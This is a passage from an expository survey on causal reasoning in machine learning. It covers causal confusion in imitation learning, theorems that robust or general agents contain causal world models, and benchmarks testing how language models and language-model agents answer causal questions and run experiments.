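The network with past positions predicted better but drove worse. Past positions reveal what the driver was just doing, so they can mislead a network in the same way as the brake light. But the experiment did not isolate this cause, and the collision counts varied widely around their averages.

### Finding the causes by acting

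De Haan and colleagues show why a learner can't solve this problem by running a causal discovery method on the demonstrations and keeping only the variables that cause the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the two variables the expert used and the added variable were all strongly related to the expert's next action. But given the previous state and action, all three became almost unrelated to it, so the PC algorithm would identify none of them as a cause. The previous state and action fully determine the current state, which violates the faithfulness assumption.

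Their own method uses interventions:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the variables each time, and tell the network which ones are hidden. With n variables, this gives a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.
2. Choose a set, let its policy perform the task once, and record the total reward.
3. Use linear regression to estimate how much each variable adds to the reward, then favour sets with useful variables in the next attempt.
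4. After enough attempts, keep the best set.

The brake-light policy would look excellent in step 1 but fail as soon as it drove in step 2. On MountainCar and Hopper, the method took tens of attempts to find the correct variables and come close to the performance of a network without the misleading variable. On Hopper, a rival method that trains the imitator to behave like the expert needed about 1,500.

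For the games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, the method then kept the information about the ball and paddles and discarded the digit. The method depends on having each cause in a separate variable. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables together, the score after 30 attempts fell from −137 to −145.

In a second version, the expert says what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree most. This version worked on MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, an older method in which an expert repeatedly advises on the situations the imitator gets into. The second version was ineffective on the Atari games.

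Letting a bad policy drive a real car is dangerous, so later researchers looked for fixes that need less trial and error. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the misleading cue is the previous action. Because the cue is known in advance, the method is simpler and learns from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary only the state in which the task starts in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a variable that influences the expert, and they test it on two simple control tasks.

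The problem persisted in 2026. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. One method for finding faulty demonstrations wrongly attributed the robot's failures to the stacked book. Another correctly attributed them to horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and rebalancing the demonstrations brought the success rate to 84%. *What Matters, When?* (2026) reports that large pretrained robot models are also sensitive to irrelevant objects in view.

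### Treating one's own choice as evidence

The imitation learners in de Haan's study relied on the wrong variable. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a related fault that occurs even if the learner predicts the expert's actions perfectly.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A learner watches many rounds without being told where the prize is, and correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the learner has to imitate the expert, all it has to guide its choice is that the expert opens each box half the time, so it picks at random and gets box 1. What should it predict is inside?

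Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. If the learner conditions on its choice, as it did when watching the expert, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

So the learner predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, and it would have done the same after picking box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

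In the causal graph, the prize's location affects both the expert's choice and what is in the opened box, so it is a confounder. The learner's choice is an intervention, which removes the arrow from the location to the choice:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

This is the adjustment formula from the hospital example, with the prize's location in place of severity. The learner predicted correctly for boxes the expert opened and incorrectly for boxes it opened itself.

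The error can persist even when the learner gets feedback. In a second example, a gambling machine has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator does not know which lever is best, pulls lever 3, and gets nothing. The probability that lever 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%, because an expert's pull would be stronger evidence than the missing payout.

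Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of imitator. The imitator that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs, while the one that treated its actions as interventions was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the calculation shows why it arises.

A language model can make the same mistake when it continues a conversation that it partly wrote. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it predicts its next sentence partly from that guess. In the training data, people who said what a restaurant served had usually seen the menu, so the model can treat its own guess as evidence. The error is small when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

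### Training that removes the error

The remedy is to train the learner on the results of its own choices. For the boxes, Ortega and colleagues' method works as follows.

1. Hide the prize at random and tell the expert where it is, but not the learner.
2. Have the learner give a probability for each box, then pick one using those probabilities.
3. Ask the expert which box to open. The learner's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that box.
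4. Open the box the learner picked, and train the learner to predict what is inside.

The learner picks without knowing where the prize is, so it finds a frog half the time. Training with the ordinary log loss therefore moves its prediction in step 4 to 50%. As with the hospital's coin-toss trial, changing the data corrects the answer while the loss stays the same. In longer tasks, the learner's own earlier actions stay in the record, and it learns from the expert's advice what to do next given what those actions revealed.

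This training needs an expert who is available to answer questions, because recorded demonstrations are not enough in general. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the learner picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place that time. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would have this problem, so the developers would have to add assumptions about what the expert knew. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) likewise argues that networks that predict the outcomes of recorded actions can predict the effects of new actions only if the records cover those actions well enough and there is a valid argument for identifying the effects.

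### Learning to experiment from someone else's records

Reading about experiments can still teach a student how to do them. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network can learn the same way.

Each task had a new random causal graph connecting five variables, A to E. An expert first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the graph it had worked out to choose the best intervention. The network learned by behavioural cloning from records of these tasks and never acted during training.

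The training graphs had 1,277 different structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, directly or indirectly. In the test graphs, E depended most strongly on D or on something that acted through D. The network had to learn this dependence from its own experiments and then use it.

The network achieved close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than those of four simpler strategies did. Two of these strategies repeated or adapted whichever experiment had worked best, and the other two used correlations between the variables. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network correctly experimented on only those five, even when that combination was absent from the training data.

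The network did much worse when the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing. It also needed varied examples. It handled new graphs less well when trained on 428 structures, and poorly when trained on 195.

The researchers tried a similar test on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. When the answer was the third feature, Chinchilla could find it by experimenting, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

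These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what anyone can infer from observational data without causal assumptions. The network's training data recorded what happened when an expert set variables to chosen values, so it was interventional. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results are still interventional data when someone only reads them in a paper. The network learned from these records how to find out what causes what, then used its own interventions to find that D affects E in a new graph.

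The results are also consistent with the two-box example. The expert with the boxes had secret knowledge, whereas Lampinen's expert worked out the graph from experiments that appear in the record. A network can copy a decision much more safely when it can see the evidence behind it. It is unclear how far this extends beyond small graphs without cycles, where the learner can try every relevant intervention.

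### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner cannot cope with new situations without causal knowledge. Their theorem uses *regret*, the difference between the expected payoff of the best possible decision and that of the learner's decision.

The theorem says that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in a sufficiently large set, an approximate causal model of the environment can be calculated from its decisions. For each variable v that affects the payoff, directly or indirectly, the calculated probabilities P′ satisfy

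|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An agent with no regret therefore reveals the exact model, including the graph. If there is some regret, the calculation may miss weak arrows.

An invented example shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether a machine will stop today, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if not. A cooling fault makes a stop more likely, but an observer doesn't know by how much. The observer tells the agent that, with probability q, someone will cause a cooling fault, and that otherwise someone will keep the machine running. If p is the chance that the machine stops after a fault, it will stop today with probability qp. The best bet changes from "run" to "stop" when qp passes 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then

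p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

The observer repeats this for days on which someone prevents cooling faults, this time mixing in a chance that someone stops the machine. The chance of a stop without a fault turns out to be 0.3. With a fault it was 0.8, so cooling faults must affect stops. Finally, the observer leaves the cooling alone and learns from the bets that the machine stops on 40% of days. If f is the share of days with a fault, then 0.8f + 0.3(1 − f) = 0.4, so f is 0.2. The observer now has the complete causal model without looking at the machine. With a longer chain of causes, the proof works backwards from the payoff in the same way.

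An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between qp = 0.45 and qp = 0.55. A switch at q = 0.625 would then show only that p is between 0.72 and 0.88.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every mixture of *local interventions*, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. This includes changes to variables the agent cannot see.
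- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, since coping with unknown shifts is harder.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, as when a weather forecast has no effect on the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The observer knows the payoff formula and the list of variables, which includes all common causes. Each variable has a finite number of possible values.

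Even then, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem.

The result depends mostly on the first assumption. Knowing the best decision after every possible intervention is already a great deal of causal knowledge, so we would expect to recover some of the model from it. It is more surprising that one agent's choices about one payoff determine the whole model. The result also implies that if observational data can't show whether X affects Y or Y affects X, no training method can reliably produce an agent that handles every shift in both. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results, which involved milder shifts.

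Most agents, including robots and drivers, affect their surroundings, so the third assumption excludes them. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theorem does not show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. The calculation also assumes unlimited exact answers about what the agent would do, and it is an open problem how many observed decisions it would need in practice.

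### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know to achieve many goals in one environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model.

In their setting, the environment is always in one of finitely many states, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The researchers prove that P can be calculated from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

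√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one goal to the other. Suppose an action succeeds 30% of the time. The agent must try it 100 times and choose in advance between two goals, "at most r successes" and "more than r successes". A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is 20 and "at most r" when r is 40. It switches when r is near 30, which reveals the success rate.

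If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07. With n = 10,001 it is at most 0.007, so an agent that succeeds at very long tasks must have accurate information about its environment. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit at n = 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability. A capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events. The limit doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, since they need to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work.

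Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the calculation in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's actions, but it can leave out causal relations within a state. A robot could learn how each of its actions changes an espresso machine's boiler pressure and gauge reading without knowing which of the two affects the other. It would need that knowledge to predict what happens if somebody else breaks the gauge. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than adapting to a new goal.

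The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to cases with randomness. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) objects that the goals in the 2025 theorem seem unnatural. Few people would ask a robot to succeed at most 30 times out of 100. That paper instead measures how much information a policy contains about its environment, an approach that also covers agents with incomplete knowledge.

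## Language models answering causal questions

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Language models often answer causal questions correctly, even though Pearl's 2018 argument implies that they should be confined to association because this training involves no interventions on the world.

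A researcher interviewed for Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* had expected language models to fail on causal questions. The researcher asked a model whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it correctly answered yes. Because this is common knowledge, the researcher then asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, an explanation that Fisher considered in 1958. The model correctly answered no.

### What text contains

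The invented hospital's records show only who got the drug and who recovered, but a medical library contains sentences such as "In a randomised trial, the drug raised recovery from 60% to 70%." That sentence gives two values of P(y | do(x)), and a model that learns to predict its last few words has learned the result of an intervention. Other texts state what causes what, or discuss what would have happened if a patient had come in sooner. Text therefore contains information from all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, even though the model observes only words.

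Pearl accepted this point soon after ChatGPT appeared. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the hierarchy's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and said he had not considered that training text might itself contain causal information. In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said instead that language models do not break the restrictions, because they take in "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me" rather than raw data. The second version is more accurate, because the causal hierarchy theorem applies only to someone who makes no causal assumptions, and text contains many such assumptions.

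Pearl added that the opinions of the people who wrote the text bias the models' answers. This could matter a good deal if the text overstates causes. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, researchers found causal language in 46% of the almost 200,000 social science articles they reviewed. The articles reported cross-sectional studies, which measure people at a single time and so are usually poor evidence of cause. When the researchers asked language models to simplify such work, the models often made the findings sound even more causal. With some prompts, though, the models' summaries overstated causes less often than the articles' own abstracts did.

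### Causal parrots or causal procedures?

Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements without being able to work them out. For example, a language model can learn from an encyclopaedia that altitude affects temperature, which a person could find out by carrying a thermometer up a mountain. In the formal version of the argument, causal facts about the world are variables in a larger causal model, and they influence which sentences people write. A language model that learns the correlations between those sentences will then give correct causal answers, but only about facts that its training text covers.

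Pearl asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had held fire. ChatGPT first warned that shooting people is dangerous, but after several prompts it explained that the second soldier's shot would have been enough to kill the prisoner. In 2023, Pearl told Mackenzie that the program still had no causal model and would not generalise. He said it would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

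Alternatively, training may also build procedures that a model can apply to a system nobody has written about. One of Pearl's arguments supports this. He told The Peterman Post that the memory needed to store correct answers to all causal questions grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so a program that always answers correctly can hardly be relying on stored answers. Pearl thinks language models avoid this problem by taking answers from the internet, but they cannot do that for a system a tester has just invented.

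There is also no sharp boundary between recall and procedure. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what models do as "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. A model might remember the steps of many arguments and combine them in a new order. Something like this must be possible, because in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics that had no published solution to repeat.

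Researchers can test whether a model recalls an answer or works it out by changing the question in a way that affects recall and procedure differently, then seeing whether the answers change. This is a better test than asking the model to show its working, which does not settle the question. Kambhampati's group found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task.

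### The founding tests

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2023. They asked GPT-4 which variable affects the other in about a hundred pairs of real variables, such as the altitude of a weather station and its average temperature. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time. The best earlier methods, which had the measurements but not the variables' names, were right about 84% of the time.

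GPT-4 was given only the names, so this was a test of knowledge. The researchers also found that the model could reproduce parts of the dataset from memory. GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of what-if questions, but Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that those questions were simple, typically changing one fact and asking what would have followed.

Corr2Cause, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced the same year, removed the names. Each item lists the correlations between letters and asks whether a causal claim follows from them. Here is an item in the same style:

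*A, B, C and D form a closed system, with no outside common causes. All pairs are correlated except A and B. Among cases with the same value of C, A and D are unrelated, and so are B and D. Does it follow that C directly causes D?*

The answer takes three steps, which are those of the PC algorithm.

1. Find the direct links. A and B are unrelated, so they have none. The correlations of D with A and B disappear once C is fixed, so D has no direct link to either. That leaves A–C, B–C and C–D.
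2. Find the colliders. A and B are both linked to C. If C affected either of them, they would be correlated with each other, but they are not. The arrows must be A → C ← B.
3. Direct the last link. If D affected C, then A and D would be separate causes of C and would be unrelated. They are correlated, so the arrow is C → D, and the answer is yes.

If A and B are instead correlated only until C is fixed, the same three links remain. But the description now also fits a graph in which D affects C, and C affects A and B, so the answer becomes no. Changing one sentence reverses the answer, and remembering facts about the world doesn't help with either version.

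Jin and colleagues tested 17 models using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing scored about 20, GPT-4 scored 29, and the best model scored 33. Further training on similar items raised one smaller model's score to 95, but it fell to 68 when the researchers changed the letters that named the variables and to 55 when they reworded the items. The model had learned something about how the items were written, and may also have learned something about causes.

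CLadder, by many of the same researchers, covers all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Each item contains a causal graph described in words, some probabilities, and a yes-or-no question. In the hospital example, a typical question would be whether treating everyone would raise the recovery rate, given the recovery rates for each severity and treatment. A program computes the correct answer from the graph and the numbers. Jin and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-4 to write down the graph, identify the type of question, derive a formula, and then calculate the answer.

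| GPT-4's accuracy on CLadder | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| With the guided steps | 83% | 67% | 62% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The guided steps helped most at the level where no causal formula is needed, so GPT-4's main weakness in 2023 seems to have been with interventions and counterfactuals themselves. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

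### Reading causes from a passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark has 4,145 short passages, each with one question for each level and five possible answers. One passage describes a heart patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours. The questions ask what caused the poor blood supply, what would happen if doctors opened the artery, and whether there would have been less damage if they had noticed the blockage at the first screening.

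To rule out recall, the researchers gave three advanced models each cause and effect without the passage, and kept only the pairs that all three labeled as having no causal link. A model relying on general knowledge would therefore tend to get these items wrong. The table shows accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Cause given in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
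| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 78% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 78% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 78% | 62% |

All of these scores are far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the models were using the passages. Giving Gemini 3 Pro a few worked examples raised its counterfactual score to 77%.

The causal hierarchy theorem is about which answers the data determine, and each passage is supposed to determine all three, so the theorem does not explain the falling scores. A simpler explanation is that the answer to the first question is in the passage, while the others have to be worked out. Li and colleagues found that mistakes on the first question mostly came from choosing true but irrelevant details. On the harder questions, the models more often strayed from the passage, as we would expect if they sometimes fall back on general knowledge.

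METER's first level is also much easier than causal discovery from data, because a passage may contain the word "caused". Zhao and colleagues note that METER's texts come mostly from Wikipedia and news, and that multiple-choice questions in general can let models use shortcuts. They also describe earlier studies in which GPT models tended to report causes where there were none, perhaps because writers often say that one event led to another but rarely that two events were unconnected. Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes made the opposite error, answering that a passage gave too little information when it gave enough.

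### Questions with no single answer

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports how six models, tested in August, answered 220 open questions such as "What if smartphones had never caught on?" Nobody knows the right answers, so the researchers scored the explanations in two ways. GPT-5.4 broke each answer down into causal links, then checked whether the text clearly supported each one. It also graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

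GPT-5.5 scored highest with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55. In science and technology, 73% of GPT-5.5's causal links passed, compared with 57% in history and society.

Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning, but their scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A score of 65 does not mean that 65% of the answers were right. A link fails if the answer was vague, but it can also fail because GPT-5.4 misread the answer when breaking it down. Clearly stated links can pass even if they are false in the real world. The judge also comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. The results show that the models' explanations often left out mechanisms that the researchers thought a good answer needed.

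### Changing the names

CLadder included stories with invented words in place of familiar names, which a model should handle badly if it only repeats familiar causal statements. GPT-4 scored 62% on stories that agreed with common sense, 63% on stories with invented words, and 60% on stories that went against common sense. With the guided steps, it scored 69%, 72% and 70%. GPT-4 was not very good at these questions, but the ability it had did not come from recognising the subject. This is evidence against the view that it only repeats familiar statements, and against Pearl's prediction that a model would have to start again when the topic changed.

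The trained model in Corr2Cause is a counterexample, since its performance dropped sharply when even the letters naming the variables were changed. However, it was a small model trained on one narrow kind of question, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained on far more varied text.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses meaningless four-letter variable names in training as well as testing. A language model writes a structural causal model as a computer program, adding one variable at a time and checking that the program still runs. Because the program can be run with any variable changed, it provides the correct answer to any causal question about the system, including counterfactuals that nobody could check in the real world.

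In a very small system, "zeft" might be 1 if exactly one of "morp" and a noise term is 1, and 0 otherwise. In one case, morp was 0 and zeft was 1. What would zeft have been if morp had been 1? The noise term must have been 1, so zeft would have been 0. This reasoning follows the abduction, action and prediction steps from the introduction. During training, the language model receives the rules and the observed values, and is rewarded for correct answers. It must predict every variable in the system, which makes it less likely to get the answer right by guessing.

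Astorga and colleagues report that this training improved answers to medical questions the models had not seen, to questions written in ordinary language instead of code, and to tests made by other researchers. The trained models also did better than larger models from the same family without this training. Practice on systems with no real-world meaning could not have taught them any medicine, so the gains must come from better procedures. The models were always given the causal rules, so the training improves their ability to use a causal model, which is a different skill from finding one in data.

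### When the story contradicts common knowledge

The reverse test keeps meaningful names but makes them misleading. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated data on a drink and people's health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. The drink was beneficial in one version and harmful in another. They called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and asked three models about its effect.

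| Name of drink | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| UltraSugar | Good | Harmful | Harmful | Good |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Good | Good | Good |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Good |

GPT-4o and Gemini followed the name every time. Claude was not misled by the name, but it gave the same answer in all four cases, so it does not seem to have used the data either. Each model got two of the four cases right, as it would have without any data. This is a clear case of recall, or at least word association, overriding evidence, but it is a single example with models from 2024 and early 2025.

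A second example used real figures on research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a higher overall success rate than women. Du and colleagues asked language models whether the data showed bias against women. Some models answered yes, and others attributed the gap to Simpson's paradox. A careful analysis supports neither answer, because women did not apply disproportionately to the most competitive fields, and no field shows a difference larger than chance could explain. Both answers had appeared in published articles about these figures, so the models may have been repeating them.

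In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness with a method that needs no answer key. They asked a model a question, changed a fact and asked again, then undid the change and asked a third time. The first and third answers should match. On school arithmetic problems, most of the models they tested were right more often than they were consistent, which suggests that the models had learned some of the answers in training and failed to account for the changed facts. On questions about short computer programs, the models were generally consistent more often than they were right.

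The check can also improve answers. A model did better on altered versions of familiar problems when the researchers had it try again until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. A match doesn't prove that the model reasoned, because it can see its first answer when it writes the third and might copy it. The models were also small open ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher it interviewed acknowledged that failures in small models may not carry over to the latest ones.

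### Letting the model calculate

Du and colleagues built a benchmark called CausalPitfalls and used it to test ten language models on 15 kinds of statistical trap, including Simpson's paradox, Berkson's paradox and confounding between a mediator and the outcome. Each dataset has more than 500 rows and comes from a simulated causal model, so the researchers know the true effect. Each question has five versions. The easiest names the confounder and tells the language model to adjust for it, and the hardest just asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

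The ten models first answered directly from the data in the prompt, then answered again after writing and running code to analyse that data. Using code improved results on every type of task and narrowed the differences between the models' results. Without code, all ten struggled most with mediators and with applying conclusions to a new population.

This favours procedure over recall. A model that writes a program to adjust for severity has produced a method that works on any dataset with the right columns. Scores from direct answers can also underestimate a model's causal ability, since few people could calculate adjusted recovery rates from 500 rows in their heads. But the confounder still has to be chosen before a program can adjust for it, and part of the gain may come from easier versions of the questions, where the prompt already specified it. CauSciBench, presented at a machine-learning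 conference in 2026, requires the model to choose both the variables and the statistical method, using data from published studies.

Language models also make mistakes when turning words into a causal program. Astorga and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a written scale that doctors use to rate stroke severity and asked it to produce the matching program. It succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts when it wrote the whole program at once, and in 52 when it added one variable at a time. A mistake in the program leads to a wrong answer even if the calculation that follows is correct.

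Recall can also help a language model answer causal questions that the data cannot settle. In the tar example, no procedure could determine from the table whether smoking also affects cancer by a route other than tar. A model can help answer that by recalling what biologists have found about tobacco smoke, but only if it sees the variables' real names. The mistake in the drink example was to give a name more weight than data that could have answered the question.

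## Language-model agents that run their own experiments

No number of records can distinguish the two coin models, but a learner that can set X itself needs only a few dozen tries.

In larger systems, the learner also has to choose what to test. A system with 25 controls allows 50 tests that move one control up or down and 1,200 that move two at once, not counting differences in how far each control is moved.

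An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, requesting an action, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents choose and use experiments in simulated systems whose causal relationships the researchers know.

### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

In the main test, ACED-Repair, the output of a production system has dropped and the agent has to recommend a fix. One of the systems is a greenhouse where irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day, far below the best rate of 25.6. This makes a micronutrient unavailable to the plants, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield.

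The agent starts with a report that gives the date the loss began and lists about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, with their units and usual levels. Many of these are misleading. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield at high doses. Canopy temperature and soil moisture vary with the yield only because all three depend on the planting date, which the records don't show.

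On each turn the agent can do one of four things:

- measure 400 units as they currently run
- set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 units and see the results
- run Python code on the data collected so far
- submit a final answer.

The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. On each turn it sees only the latest result and its own notes, but its code can still use the earlier data.

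A structural causal model generates all the results. The names are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help. They grade the recommended fix by running it in the model:

benefit = (outcome with the fix − outcome with no change) / (outcome with the best fix − outcome with no change)

The outcome here is the average of a true objective, which the agent never sees and which can differ from the reported output. A fix works if its benefit, the fraction of the best possible improvement it achieves, is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the best irrigation rate raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, so a working fix would have to raise it to at least about 1,005.

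The agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the signals that are only confounded with the outcome, and stating whether raising each effective control helps or harms. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if the fix works and the explanation is mostly correct.

### How often the repairs worked

Twelve models each attempted 54 systems, and the three best attempted each one three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. More answers contained a working fix, with 53% for Astra, 44% for Sol and 38% for Opus.

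The systems have nine causal structures, many of which appeared in earlier cases. The table shows the share of systems that each model fixed. Opus's figures come from a larger set of 540.

| What makes the system hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The records cover only selected cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
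| The correlation has the wrong sign | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control changes the reported output but not the true objective | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The best dose is neither high nor low | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| There are two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

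The GPT-6 figures come from 18 attempts per structure, so 6% is a single success. In systems with two independent causes, agents rarely recommended fixes for both. If the causes matter equally, fixing one recovers about half the loss, far short of the 90% required. The subgroup systems also have a second cause. Opus wrote exactly the right subgroup policy three times, but left out the fix for the second cause each time.

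Chen and colleagues also gave 17 models questions that already specified what to compare, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine answered at least 96% of these yes-or-no questions correctly with at least one agent design. On a harder set, which included choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected outcome, Opus reached 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%.

Gemini could therefore answer a specified causal question well, yet it almost never repaired a system. But the two tests differ in other ways. GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but scored only 41% to 77% on the harder questions, depending on the agent design. This may be because agents had just four turns to answer.

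### Where the investigations stopped

The simulator can grade every combination of settings an agent tried, so Chen and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of investigations that reached each stage in a model's first run. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the cause.

| Stage reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
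|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever on its own | 94 | 91 | 59 | 67 | 67 | 57 | 15 |
| Also in the helpful direction | 89 | 87 | 44 | 63 | 59 | 54 | 13 |
| Ran a working fix | 50 | 44 | 39 | 33 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Recommended a working fix | 50 | 50 | 39 | 33 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Also explained the fault | 41 | 43 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

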